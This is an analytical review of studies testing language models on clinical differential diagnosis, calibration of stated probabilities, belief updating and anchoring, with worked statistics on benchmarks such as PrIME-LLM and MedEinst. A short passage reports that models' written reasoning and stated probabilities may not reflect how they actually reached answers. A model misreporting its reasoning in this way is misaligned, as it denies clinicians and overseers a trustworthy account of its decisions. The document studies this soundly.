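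The two agreed 88.9% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.76. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the maximum possible: (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). Chance agreement here was therefore a little over half.

The judge model in CPC-Bench matched physicians' grades 86% of the time, which is close to the agreement between the two internists, although the cases and grading rules differed. A judge model therefore appears nearly as reliable as a second doctor for checking whether a list contains a known answer. But grades from physicians who disagree on one decision in nine can't show which of two models is better when their scores differ by two or three points. The 86% agreement is also weak evidence of how well a judge model would grade the rest of the list, where the grader must decide which omissions matter.

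### The study behind the 80% headline

The most widely reported test of whole differentials is *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, mostly from the Mass General Brigham hospital group in Boston, tested 21 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and xAI on 29 teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference known in North America as the Merck Manual. Each case begins with the patient's history and examination and asks about the differential, then moves on to tests, the final diagnosis and treatment. As a case progressed, its earlier parts and the model's answers to them stayed in context. Each model went through every case three times.

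Reports of the results usually give two numbers, one for the differential and one for the final diagnosis. According to the paper's abstract, as quoted by Science-Based Medicine, every model's failure rate on the differential exceeded 80%, with a range of 90% to 100%. Failure rates on the final diagnosis ranged from 9% to 39%, so the best model got 91% right and the worst 61%. Mass General Brigham's press release, *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, says that all the models got more than 90% of final diagnoses right, which does not fit the abstract's range.

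The differential figure became more alarming as it spread, and neither of the two reports below describes what the researchers counted. In *AI fails at primary patient diagnosis more than 80% of the time*, Iraola Iribarren (2026) wrote for Euronews that models fail to produce an appropriate early diagnosis. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Chatbots Frequently Misdiagnose Medical Cases, Study Finds* (2026) changed this to incorrect diagnoses in over 80% of cases with incomplete information.

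Readers answer the manual's questions by selecting all the options that apply. In Merck Manuals' *Chest Pain in a 62-yr-old Man*, the question is "which of the following differential diagnoses cannot be excluded at this time?" MSD Manuals' *74 YO Woman with an episode of confusion* narrows this to "common and/or dangerous" conditions. The test set may not have included these two cases, but Rao and colleagues say they posed every question exactly as the manual does.

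Asking which diagnoses should stay on the list is different from asking which are most likely. A history and an examination rarely exclude a disease completely, so what stays on the list depends on how unlikely a condition must be before one drops it. Two good doctors could agree on how likely each condition is and still choose different thresholds.

It is less clear how much of the list the models had to come up with on their own. Marc Succi, the senior author, says in TechTarget's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning, study finds* that the model "has to form its own differential". The paper describes graders matching the model's free text to the manual's predefined options. If the models saw those options, as the phrase "exactly as presented" suggests, the task was to choose among them. Otherwise, the models had to reproduce a list they had never seen, and a sensible candidate outside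 it might have received no credit.

Nine medical students graded the responses against the manual's answer key. A response got full credit only if it included every correct option and left out every incorrect one. Only one student graded each response, so the study couldn't measure how often graders agreed. An answer key leaves less room for opinion than the Bond scale, but the students still had to decide whether a passing mention of a disease counted as selecting it.

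The researchers turned off web search and left optional reasoning modes disabled. Models such as Claude 4.5 Opus therefore ran without a feature many users would have had on, though models such as o1, which always reason before answering, presumably still did so. Rao and colleagues call the results a baseline, and a largely favourable review on Peter Attia MD, a physician's health website, makes the same point.

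### Why partly right answers became failures

Peter Attia MD also reports an average accuracy of about 75% on the differential questions. A model can be 75% accurate and fail more than 80% of the time only if partly right answers count toward accuracy but are also counted as failures.

Suppose a question has seven options and the model judges each one independently, with a 75% chance of being right. It gets all seven right 13% of the time (0.75⁷) and fails the other 87%. With ten options it would fail 94% of the time. Someone who was right about each option 90% of the time would still fail more than half the seven-option questions. The judgements are not actually independent and the number of options may vary, so this only shows how quickly small errors add up under the all-or-nothing rule.

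The 75% accuracy is also hard to interpret. If five of the seven options are correct, a model that selects all seven gets 71% of the judgements right without reading the case. We would need to know how many options were correct in each question, and how many the model selected, to judge the accuracy.

Differential diagnosis was still the models' weakest stage under the more lenient scoring. After adjusting for other factors, Rao and colleagues found accuracy 21 percentage points lower on differential questions than on final diagnosis questions. *Assessing the Utility of ChatGPT Throughout the Entire Clinical Workflow* (Rao, Pang and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, found a similar gap. It gave an early version of ChatGPT a point for each correct decision about an option, and the model scored 60.3% on the differential and 76.9% on the final diagnosis.

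The models have more trouble with the differential questions than with the final diagnosis question, but the gap is far smaller than the failure rates suggest. Part of the gap must also come from having more evidence, because the final diagnosis question comes after the test results, when any doctor should do better.

### The PrIME-LLM score

Rao and colleagues also introduced a single score for the whole sequence, which they call PrIME-LLM. They plot a model's accuracy in five areas (differential diagnosis, choice of tests, final diagnosis, treatment and miscellaneous questions) along five equally spaced axes and join the points. The score is the area of this polygon divided by the area for a model with 100% on every axis. If the accuracies are a₁ to a₅ in order around the plot, this works out as:

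Score = (a₁a₂ + a₂a₃ + a₃a₄ + a₄a₅ + a₅a₁) / 5

The researchers chose an area to reward models that do well in every part of the process, but the invented examples below show that the area rewards them only weakly.

| Accuracy on the five axes, in order | Average | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75, 0.85, 0.95, 0.90, 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.757 |
| 0.87 on all five | 0.87 | 0.757 |
| 0.50, 0.50, 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.554 |
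| 0.50, 0.90, 0.50, 0.90, 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.522 |
| 0.74 on all five | 0.74 | 0.548 |

The first model is noticeably worse at differential diagnosis than at anything else, yet it scores the same as a perfectly even model. The first row's score is (0.6375 + 0.8075 + 0.855 + 0.81 + 0.675) / 5. The third and fourth rows contain the same five numbers in a different order, and the score changes because each accuracy is multiplied by its neighbours. When the two weak areas are side by side, the lopsided model scores higher than the balanced one in the last row.

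The order therefore matters in principle, and the paper gives no reason for the one it uses. The order makes little difference when a model's numbers are as even as those in the study. Swapping the second and third numbers in the first row lowers the score only from 0.757 to 0.754.

For such models the score is close to the square of the average accuracy. The 21 models' overall accuracies ran from 0.81 to 0.90, which gives 0.66 to 0.81 when squared. Their actual PrIME-LLM scores ran from 0.64 for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 0.78 for Grok 4. The researchers present the wider spread as evidence that ordinary accuracy hides important differences, but squaring accounts for most of it. The two measures also rank the models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.98. Accuracy on the differential diagnosis axis alone is more informative about that skill than either overall measure.

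Models built for reasoning averaged 0.76 and the others 0.67. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the reasoning group also contained most of the newer models, and some models in that group ran with reasoning off.

### Do the models settle on one answer too early?

Rao and colleagues attribute the poor results to models' tendency to "collapse prematurely" onto single answers, whereas clinicians keep several possibilities open. In Healthcare Innovation's *Implications of AI Chatbots Performing Poorly at Differential Diagnosis*, Succi said he believes the limit is inherent in how the models work, because they predict patterns and need a lot of information to do so. Girish Nadkarni of Mount Sinai, who had no part in the study, gave a similar explanation in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is a chatbot your doctor?* (2026).

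The failure rate can't show whether premature closure explains the failures. A model fails a question if it selects only one of five correct options, but also if it selects all five and adds an incorrect sixth out of caution, which is the opposite of premature closure. To tell these errors apart, one would have to count the correct options the models left out and the incorrect ones they added. The 2023 study gives some reason to expect added options, since ChatGPT lost marks on other questions by recommending unnecessary tests.

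In the same interview, Succi said the models failed to get "the full list", which is more exact than most of the news coverage. The phrase summarizes the scoring fairly and doesn't imply that the models produced only one diagnosis.

Outside commentators mostly accepted the researchers' interpretation. Susana Manso García, a Spanish family doctor, praised the design in Science Media Centre Spain's *AI models are still not reliable for unsupervised medical diagnosis*. She also noted that grading by students introduces some subjectivity, that the models may have seen the published cases in training, and that few others have validated PrIME-LLM. Prior exposure would normally make the models look better, so it can't explain the failures. Steven Novella, a neurologist who edits Science-Based Medicine, expects models to do even worse in a clinic, where nobody has organized the case information beforehand.

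The Boston emergency department experiment gives some reason to doubt that prediction, because o1 worked from real notes and did better than both internists at the first assessment. Rao and colleagues also tested o1, and it failed more than 80% of their differential questions. The results don't contradict each other, because the Boston experiment measured whether any of up to five candidates was right, while Rao and colleagues measured whether the whole selection matched an answer key. Which result matters more depends on the use. A doctor who wants a reminder of what else to consider can ignore an extra candidate, but a patient who has only the chatbot may not know that a dangerous diagnosis is missing.

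The Rao study did not compare the models with physicians, and the researchers say they did not design it to. Without doctors' answers to the same questions, nobody can tell how much of an 80% failure rate is due to the models and how much to the marking rule. The newest models in the study, including Gemini 3.0 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus, were from late 2025, and no one appears to have published a repeat of the test with their successors.

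## Giving candidates probabilities and revising them

A ranked list doesn't show how much more likely one candidate is than the next. A pulmonary embolism in second place could have a probability of 40% or 2%, and a doctor would act differently on each. A language model has no table of probabilities for its candidates, so anyone who wants these numbers has to extract them from its output. These are called elicited probabilities.

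### Three ways to read a model's confidence

The simplest way to get a probability for a diagnosis is to ask the model, for example, how likely the patient is to have an embolism. The model generates the percentage as it does any other text, and nothing ensures that the percentage is consistent with the rest of its output.

A tester can also ask the model the same question many times and count the answers. If 40 runs out of 100 put embolism first, the estimated probability of embolism is 40%. This measures how consistent the model is, but a model can consistently give the wrong answer. The percentage also depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses tokens. Raising it spreads the answers over more diseases even though the information about the patient is the same.

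The third way requires access to the raw scores that the model computes for each possible next token. The tester offers fixed answers, such as A for "yes" and B for "no", and normalises their scores z_A and z_B so that they add up to 1:

P(A) = e^(z_A) / (e^(z_A) + e^(z_B))

The same formula works for a longer list of candidates, with one term per candidate in the denominator. The results add up to 1 even if the correct diagnosis isn't among the options. They are also the model's probabilities of writing each option's letter, which can depend on the wording of the question as well as on the patient.

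All three methods record how a model responds to a prompt, and they can give different numbers. They don't show whether the model has anything like an inner belief about the patient.

### Calibration, and a test on 660 patients

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70% of the diagnoses it gives with 70% confidence turn out to be correct. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the answers into groups by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

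ECE = Σ (answers in group / all answers) × |share correct − average confidence|

Suppose a model makes 100 diagnoses. It states 90% confidence in 50 of them and gets 35 right (70%), and it states 60% confidence in the other 50 and gets 30 right (60%). The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.20 and 0, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10. The model could have scored a perfect 0 by stating 65% every time, because 65 of the 100 diagnoses were right. But giving every diagnosis the same confidence wouldn't help anyone decide which ones to trust, so testers also need to check whether stated confidence is higher for right diagnoses than for wrong ones.

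In a paper subtitled "next-word probability is not pre-test probability", Gao and colleagues made both checks on records from 660 hospital patients. Physicians had reviewed the charts and found sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) in 43% of the patients, an abnormal heart rhythm in 16% and congestive heart failure in 11%. The researchers turned each patient's age, vital signs and blood results into text and gave it to two open models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama3-70B-chat. They asked each model for a percentage and, separately, normalised its scores for "yes" and "no".

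Neither number separated the patients who had a condition from those who didn't. When a patient with the condition was randomly paired with one without it, the patient with the condition got the higher stated percentage 50.9% of the time and the higher normalised score 49.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The normalised scores all fell between 0.323 and 0.337. An ordinary statistical classifier trained on the same records did better for all three conditions.

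Yet for sepsis, those almost constant scores had an ECE of 0.07, slightly better than the classifier's 0.09. This is because 43% of patients had sepsis, so an answer of about 33% was not far off on average. The same answer was much too high for the two rarer conditions, and the ECE rose to between 0.18 and 0.25.

The stated percentages were usually worse and were unstable. Llama's expected calibration error (ECE) for heart failure was 0.77, so it gave very high probabilities for a condition that only one patient in nine had. When the researchers added the patient's sex to the description, the ECE fell to 0.01. Unless the drop reflects an error in the table, Llama's stated probabilities depended far more on the prompt than on the patient.

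Gao and colleagues also trained a classifier on the models' internal representations of the text. For sepsis, it did nearly as well as the classifier trained on the raw records. So the internal representations contained useful information about the patient that the stated percentages and normalised scores didn't convey. This doesn't show that the models had identified who had sepsis, because the classifier learned from the patients' diagnoses which representations indicated it.

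Both models date from 2023 or 2024, and they judged a string of blood results with no complaint or history. The study gives good reason to distrust probabilities from those models, but weaker reason to distrust those from current models. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) cites a newer working paper on simulated patients in which stated confidence carried some information about accuracy.

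### Do the numbers match the model's decisions?

A model can be badly calibrated and still act on the probabilities it states, as an overconfident doctor does. Yamin, Tang and colleagues tested whether models act on their stated probabilities (*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, 2026). In one conversation, they asked a model how likely it was that a patient had a condition. In another, they gave it the same patient and had it diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide.

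A model may give two patients the same 30% probability of heart disease but diagnose it in only one. If such choices are right more often than chance, the model's decisions contain information that is missing from its stated probabilities. This test doesn't require any assumption about how the model weighs a missed disease against a false alarm.

The researchers ran four models on four tasks, covering heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children. In all 16 combinations of model and task, the decision carried information about the patient's true condition that the stated probability did not. The amount was small for the strongest models. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the condition by an average of 4.9% for GPT-5 with high reasoning effort and 15.2% for Llama 4 Scout, a smaller model from Meta.

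A model should also diagnose the condition more often as its stated probability rises. This clearly happened in 9 of the 16 combinations, while one went against the pattern. The best models' stated probabilities therefore seem to be a usable but incomplete guide to how those models will act. Yamin and colleagues point out that even a model that passed both tests could be misreporting its beliefs, since the tests only compare one kind of output with another.

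### What a good revision requires

When a new finding arrives, the model should revise each candidate's probability in the direction and by the amount that Bayes' rule gives. The revised probabilities must also reflect base rates, meaning how common each disease is.

Related findings should not be counted as if they were independent. Suppose embolism has a probability of 10%, and a fast pulse is four times as likely with embolism as without it. If the patient has a fast pulse, the odds of embolism rise from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of 31%. The patient then mentions a racing heart, which taken alone is also four times as likely with embolism. Multiplying by four again would give odds of 16:9, or 64%. But the racing heart is just the fast pulse as the patient feels it, so the probability should stay close to 31%.

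A model's probabilities can also be checked for consistency without knowing the correct diagnosis. Before a test, the probability of a disease should equal the average of its probabilities after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is. For example, a model might give embolism a 30% probability and a positive scan a 50% probability, then put embolism at 70% after a positive scan and 10% after a negative one. The weighted average is 40%, which contradicts the original 30%. Yamin and colleagues found that models' probabilities typically broke this rule by much more than those of a statistical model trained on the patient data. The models that acted most consistently on their stated probabilities did not necessarily follow the rule well.

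### Estimates before and after a test result

*Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses* (Rodman, Buckley and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known comparison with clinicians, though it is now dated. It used five short cases from a survey that 553 US practitioners, most of them doctors, had completed in 2018 and 2019. For each case, the practitioners had estimated the probability of a disease before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. The researchers ran GPT-4 on each case 100 times. Brodeur and colleagues later did the same with o1-preview, a 2024 model.

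The table gives the median estimates for four of the cases, in percent, beside a reference range from the scientific literature.

| Case | Reference | Clinicians | GPT-4 | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, before test | 25–42 | 80 | 72 | 70 |
| after positive | 46–65 | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| after negative | 10–19 | 50 | 25 | 29 |
| Breast cancer, before test | 0.2–0.3 | 5 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| after positive | 3–9 | 50 | 7.8 | 2.8 |
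| after negative | under 0.05 | 5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Cardiac ischaemia, before test | 1–4.4 | 10 | 2.5 | 5 |
| after positive | 2–11 | 70 | 69 | 11 |
| after negative | 0.4–2.5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Urinary infection, before test | 0–1 | 20 | 26 | 15 |
| after positive | 0–8.3 | 80 | 90 | 90 |
| after negative | 0–0.1 | 5 | 5 | 1 |

GPT-4's average error was smaller than the clinicians' before the test and after a negative result, but not consistently after a positive one. Part of its advantage came from consistency, because the clinicians' answers varied widely and the extreme ones raised their average error.

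A probability given after a test can be wrong because the probability before the test was wrong or because it was revised by the wrong amount. The revision can be measured separately by converting each probability *p* to odds, *p* / (1 − *p*), and dividing the odds after the test by the odds before it, which gives the factor by which the odds changed. The factors below are rough because they come from group medians.

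For breast cancer, the reference figures imply that a positive test multiplies the odds by 10 to 50. The clinicians reasonably multiplied them by 19, but ended at 50% because they had started about twenty times too high. GPT-4 also started too high, but it multiplied the odds by only 6, so the two errors partly cancelled and its final estimate fell within the reference range.

In the cardiac case, GPT-4's initial probability was within the reference range, but it multiplied the odds by about 86 after a positive stress test. The largest factor consistent with the reference figures is 12. o1-preview multiplied the odds by about 2, which fits the reference. This was the only case where Brodeur and colleagues found o1-preview closer to the reference range than both GPT-4 and the clinicians.

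Both models failed the urinary case. The question presented it as an infection, but the patient had bacteria in the urine without symptoms, which doctors don't count as an infection. Some clinicians noticed this, but Rodman and colleagues think GPT-4 accepted the label. After a positive result, half of its 100 estimates of the probability of infection were between 90% and 95%. These estimates were close together but wrong, so agreement between repeated runs doesn't show that a model is accurate.

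The fifth case was a textbook calculation that gave the necessary figures. GPT-4 answered 2%, which was correct, while the clinicians' median answer was 95%. So the model could do the arithmetic when it had the numbers, and its errors in the other cases came from numbers it had supplied. Five cases are far too few to rank anyone, and both models are long out of date.

### Following a patient whose condition changes

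Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, examined how a model revises a risk estimate over a patient's first day in intensive care. They used records of 2,000 patients, half of whom later needed a ventilator. At up to four points, the model estimated the risk that the patient would need one within 24 hours. The study covers a single risk rather than a differential, but it allows a close look at how a model revises a probability.

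The researchers held the model's earlier estimate fixed and added breathing measurements that were slightly, moderately or much worse, or better by the same amounts. Their main model, Qwen3-8B, raised its estimate in at least 97% of cases when the measurements got worse and lowered it in at least 87% when they improved. Stronger evidence almost always produced a larger change. Redundant evidence produced no change 97% of the time, which is encouraging, but recognizing that two different findings share a cause is probably harder.

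It is less clear whether the estimates changed by the right amount, because the study has no reference figure for how large the changes should have been. Much worse measurements raised the estimate by 45 percentage points on average, and much better ones lowered it by 26. The starting estimates had more room to rise than to fall, which explains part of the difference, but some remained after the researchers adjusted for this. Zeng and Zhang treat the imbalance as a fault, and it may be one, but Bayes' rule doesn't require equal changes, because a fall in oxygen can be stronger evidence than an equal rise.

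In another experiment, the researchers kept the patient's data fixed and changed only the earlier estimate that the prompt attributed to the model. Raising it from 10% to 90% raised the new estimate by 26 percentage points. An earlier estimate should affect the new one only to the extent that it reflects information missing from the current data. This one reflected none because the researchers had made it up, but the model had no way to detect that.

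Including the model's real earlier estimates also made the new estimate less accurate in 46% of cases and more accurate in 30%. Average error rose in all eight models tested, by between 0.4 and 3.6 points. Telling Qwen to look at the current evidence first, or warning it that the earlier estimate might be wrong, weakened the earlier estimate's influence on the new one by less than 1.5 points and did not reduce the error.

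All eight models were fairly small, with at most 32 billion parameters, and Qwen3-8B predicted ventilation barely better than chance. Given a random pair of snapshots, only one of which came before ventilation, it assigned that one the higher risk about 54% of the time. A model may rely on an earlier number because it can infer so little from the measurements, so these results might not apply to stronger models.

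### Script concordance testing

Medical schools have long had a test specifically for revising diagnoses, called the script concordance test. A typical question describes a patient and gives a hypothesis, such as pulmonary embolism, then adds one finding, such as a swollen calf, and asks how much the finding changes the likelihood of the hypothesis. The answer is a rating from −2 (much less likely) through 0 (no effect) to +2 (much more likely). Some questions ask about a treatment or test instead of a diagnosis.

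A panel of experienced doctors rates the same question, since it has no single correct answer. In the usual scoring method, the panel's most popular rating earns a full point. Any other rating earns the number of panellists who chose it divided by the number who chose the most popular one. If six of ten panellists choose +1, three choose +2 and one chooses 0, those ratings earn 1, 0.5 and 0.17 points, and −1 earns nothing because nobody chose it.

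Liam McCoy and colleagues assembled 750 such questions from ten collections for *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?* (2025), a preprint that compares four models with 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 senior doctors. GPT-4o scored 63.6%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 58.8%, o1-preview 58.5% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 54.4%. The models matched or beat students on several collections but scored below senior residents and senior doctors. The same models score much higher on multiple-choice medical exams.

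The published version covers ten models. According to Jiang and colleagues, these models chose +2 and −2 too often and rarely chose 0. They suggest that training models to reason at length may encourage them to commit too early. Of the four models in the preprint, only o1-preview reasons before answering. Its lower score fits this idea, but o1-preview also differs from GPT-4o in other ways.

The 2026 revision of *ER-Reason* (Mehandru, Garg and colleagues, 2025) provides a better comparison because it tests two models both with and without extended reasoning. Its 194 cases are built from real emergency department notes, and each has three to five candidates. At every step, the model receives a new piece of evidence, rates its effect on a candidate from −2 to +2 and ranks the whole list again. Two emergency physicians independently rated every step, and a third settled disagreements.

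The researchers measured agreement with a weighted Cohen's kappa, in which a rating that is one step off counts a quarter as much as one that is four steps off. GPT-5.2 scored 0.677 without extended reasoning and 0.676 with it, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.662 and 0.652. Extended reasoning made Claude's rankings significantly worse and had no clear effect on GPT-5.2's. It was linked to overreaction only in Claude, which claimed that a finding mattered 418 times without extended reasoning and 737 times with it. GPT-5.2's count fell from 354 to 323.

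Revising step by step did not obviously hurt the final answer. In a study by Mehandru and colleagues, seven of the eight models picked the right diagnosis more often at the end of the steps than when they received all the evidence at once. GPT-5.2 was right 69.6% of the time at the end of the steps and 61.3% of the time with all the evidence at once. However, the study also reports that accuracy fell as evidence accumulated, and Mehandru and colleagues suspect that early errors carried forward.

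When the researchers gave the models the physicians' written rationale for each step, agreement rose to between 0.72 and 0.81. They take this as a sign that the models lack structure more than knowledge. However, one rationale they quote describes embolism as "the least likely diagnosis", which nearly tells the model the answer.

The main objection to these tests is that the experts disagree. The two physicians in *ER-Reason* chose exactly the same rating only 52.6% of the time. Their final rankings correlated at 0.77, while the best model's correlated with the agreed ranking at 0.63, so the models still had room to improve. Partial credit is a fair way to handle disagreement if all the panellists' views are defensible, but it also rewards mistakes they share. The clinicians in the 2018–2019 survey overreacted to a positive stress test, and a panel of similar doctors would give full marks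 to a model that did the same.

The ratings are also words rather than probabilities, so a model that uses "much more likely" more freely than doctors do will look overconfident even if its probabilities are sound. And because the questions cover only the shift in likelihood, a model could do well while getting the base rate badly wrong, as the clinicians did with breast cancer.

### A proposed rubric, and what written reasoning shows

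*A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning*, posted in September 2026 and revised in October, proposes a scale for judging belief updating in free text. It has the same three authors as the 2026 review. The scale covers all the requirements above and doesn't require the model to give explicit probabilities.

| Score | How the model revises its list |
|---|---|
| 1 | Leaves it unchanged after important new evidence, or moves it the wrong way |
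| 2 | Sees that the evidence matters but reacts far too much or too little |
| 3 | Moves it the right way, with too little regard for starting probabilities or the strength of the evidence |
| 4 | Revises it appropriately, with a slight error in size |
| 5 | Gets direction and size right, allows for base rates and avoids double counting |

Graders use this scale only when a case unfolds in steps or otherwise lets them see a change of mind. In a full-information test, they mark the item as not applicable.

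Nobody has yet validated the rubric. Its developers say they have not tested whether graders agree, whether it measures what it should or whether it is useful in practice, and they recommend piloting it on 10 to 20 cases first. Graders could disagree because scores 2 and 3 overlap. GPT-4's jump in probability from 2.5% to 69% after the stress test would seem to deserve a 2 for overreacting, but a grader could justify a 3 because the estimate moved in the right direction but GPT-4 misjudged the strength of the evidence.

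This scale, like the rubric's others, covers only what a model writes, which may not reflect how it weighed the candidates. Jiang and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which planted cues steered models' answers but never appeared in the models' explanations.

One medical study, by Afolabi and colleagues, directly tests whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning. They deleted the reasoning steps one at a time and checked whether the answer changed. Only about 10% of the steps changed the answer when deleted, and deleting a step improved the answer about as often as it made it worse. This suggests that much of the reasoning was written to fit an answer the model would have given anyway. But the study covered only three models on multiple-choice questions, and deleting one step at a time can't distinguish a step that had no effect from one whose content appears elsewhere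 in the reasoning.

A tester could check a model's explanation of its differential by changing the case. If the model cites a swollen calf as its reason for suspecting embolism, the tester can remove that finding and see whether embolism drops down the list. If embolism keeps its place, the explanation is in doubt. A drop would show that the swelling affected the ranking, though the model may still have used it differently from how it described.

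## Anchoring on early findings and typical pictures

Researchers use "anchoring" for two different errors. A model may rely too heavily on what it read first, or it may keep favoring the disease the case most resembles even though a discriminating finding contradicts that diagnosis. Both errors leave the wrong diagnosis at the top of the list, so a single wrong answer rarely shows which one occurred.

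An example from Diyasena and colleagues shows why anchoring can be hard to identify. A patient with known epilepsy collapses, and a heart tracing shows complete heart block, an electrical fault that can cause fainting. Under their definitions, a model that answers "seizure" has anchored, because it relied on the opening information and ignored what came later. But a collapse in someone with epilepsy is also the typical picture of a seizure, and the model might have given the same answer if the epilepsy had been mentioned last. The error would then belong in another of their categories, choosing a diagnosis because it fits a textbook pattern.

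A tester can separate the two kinds of anchoring by changing one thing at a time. To detect anchoring on early findings, the tester keeps every finding but changes the order, for instance by putting the heart tracing first. If the answer changes, the order influenced it. To detect anchoring on the typical picture, the tester keeps the order but changes the deciding finding, using one version of the case with a normal tracing and one with heart block. If the model answers "seizure" to both, the tracing did not affect its answer.

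### Changing the finding that decides the case

*MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents 5,383 pairs of cases covering 49 diseases. Each pair has a control case and an altered version with a different correct diagnosis. The name refers to the Einstellung effect, psychologists' term for sticking to a familiar solution when it no longer fits the problem.

In one pair, a 22-year-old smoker has sudden stabbing chest pain, breathlessness, a fast pulse and low oxygen, and a family history of pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). In the control, he has also had a pneumothorax himself, and the reference diagnosis is another pneumothorax. The twin differs only in that his own history lists deep vein thrombosis (a clot that can travel to the lungs) instead, which changes the reference diagnosis to pulmonary embolism. The model in the example answered pneumothorax both times.

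The patients come from DDXPlus, the synthetic dataset in which a rule-based program gives each patient a differential with probabilities. Chen and colleagues kept only patients whose true condition and closest alternative had probabilities within 0.5 percentage points of each other. A language model then replaced the finding that favoured the true condition with one typical of the alternative. Chen and colleagues kept the original and altered cases as a pair if at least two of three other models agreed that the altered case pointed to the alternative. Four physicians reviewed 1,500 pairs and judged 96.1% valid.

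The main score is the bias trap rate:

Bias trap rate = pairs where the model solves the control but gives the twin the same answer / pairs where the model solves the control

The last two columns below follow from the published figures. They show what else happened to the twins of solved controls.

| Model | Controls solved | Bias trap rate | Twin also solved | Some third diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
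| GPT-5 | 54.3% | 51.9% | 29% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.6% | 60.9% | 20% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.1% | 43.0% | 29% | 28% |
| Baichuan-M2-32B | 45.0% | 66.1% | 16% | 18% |

Claude's trap rate is well below GPT-5's, but Claude solved no more of the twins. It more often gave a diagnosis that was neither the old answer nor the correct one, which lowers the trap rate without helping the patient. Even the agent that Chen and colleagues built to counter the effect gave the old answer on the twins of a third of the controls it had solved.

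The near-tie between the two diagnoses helps explain why the models solved only about half of the controls, since even the program that generated the patients could barely separate the two conditions. It also means that a trap rate around 50% doesn't by itself show a strong pull towards the old answer. A model that ignored the deciding finding and picked one of the two diagnoses at random would solve half the controls and then give the old answer to half of their twins, for a trap rate of 50%. This comparison is rough because there were 49 possible diagnoses.

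The models still favoured the old diagnosis somewhat. When they gave one of the two diagnoses for a twin, GPT-5 chose the old one 64% of the time and Gemini 75%. Part of this comes from the scoring, because counting only solved controls selects pairs in which the model already leaned towards the old diagnosis.

On the other hand, the near-tie makes the twins a fair test. The two conditions were almost equally likely given the original finding, so replacing it with one that favours the rival condition should put the rival clearly ahead. By the program's probabilities, the twins should have been easier than the controls. GPT-5 solved only 29% of the twins, which is a real failure to use the new finding.

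In just over 35% of GPT-5's errors, its written reasoning never mentioned the altered finding. In another 43% it mentioned the finding but hardly analysed it, and in 22% it explained the finding away. GPT-5 classified the errors itself, with people checking a sample, and a model's written reasoning may not show how it reached its answer.

The test also gives no credit to a model that ranks embolism a close second. A previous clot makes embolism much more likely, but it doesn't rule out a collapsed lung, and a sensible doctor would check for both. In the example, the altered line follows a long list of symptoms, so a model could also fail the twin because it neglects late findings. Moving the clot to the first line would show whether the order of the findings contributed to the failure.

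### Are stronger models more prone to it?

Chen and colleagues think that more capable models are more vulnerable because they have learned the usual patterns so well that they filter out evidence against them. They call this "Stronger Priors, Stronger Blindness". GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which solved the most controls, did have trap rates above 50%.

The other models don't fit the claim well. Baichuan-M2-32B, a medical model of modest size, had the highest trap rate of all. Among Alibaba's Qwen3 models, the trap rate was 54.2% for the version with 14 billion parameters and 43.3% for the one with 235 billion. Across the 15 individual models, the correlation between control accuracy and trap rate works out at 0.49, but drops to 0.26 without the two weakest, which solved fewer than 15% of the controls. Chen and colleagues report no meaningful correlation between size and robustness.

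The trap rates also come from different cases, because each model's rate covers only the controls it solved. GPT-5 solved about 2,900, while the weakest model solved about 350, which may have been unusually clear-cut. A fairer comparison would use only pairs whose controls every model solved. GPT-5 also got both cases right more often than any other individual model, in 15.8% of all pairs. The evidence supports the weaker claim that high accuracy on ordinary cases doesn't protect a model from this error.

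### When the common disease is the right answer

Favouring a common disease is often a correct use of base rates. It is an error only when the evidence for a rarer disease outweighs the difference in how common the two are. Suppose, using invented figures, that flu is 200 times as common as early HIV infection among patients with fever and a sore throat, and that one patient has a finding 20 times as likely with HIV as with flu. Flu is still ahead by 10 to 1, and a model that ranks it first is right. If a test result then comes back that is 1,000 times as likely with HIV, the odds become 100 to 1 in favour of HIV, and a model that still ranks flu first is giving the result too little weight.

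The near-ties between diagnoses in MedEinst hold only under the base rates in DDXPlus. Chen and colleagues found high trap rates for pulmonary embolism and early HIV infection, which they attribute to the models' tendency to fall back on common conditions such as flu and anxiety. In real clinics flu is far more common than early HIV, so a model that applied real base rates might reasonably keep flu first in some of these cases.

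A disease can also be common in a model's training text without being common in patients. Diyasena and colleagues give the example of a young woman with a mobile breast lump. A model may answer breast cancer because its training text contains so much about that disease, although a fibroadenoma, a harmless growth, is much more likely at her age. The model needs to give more weight to base rates in this case.

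### Questions with a misleading cue

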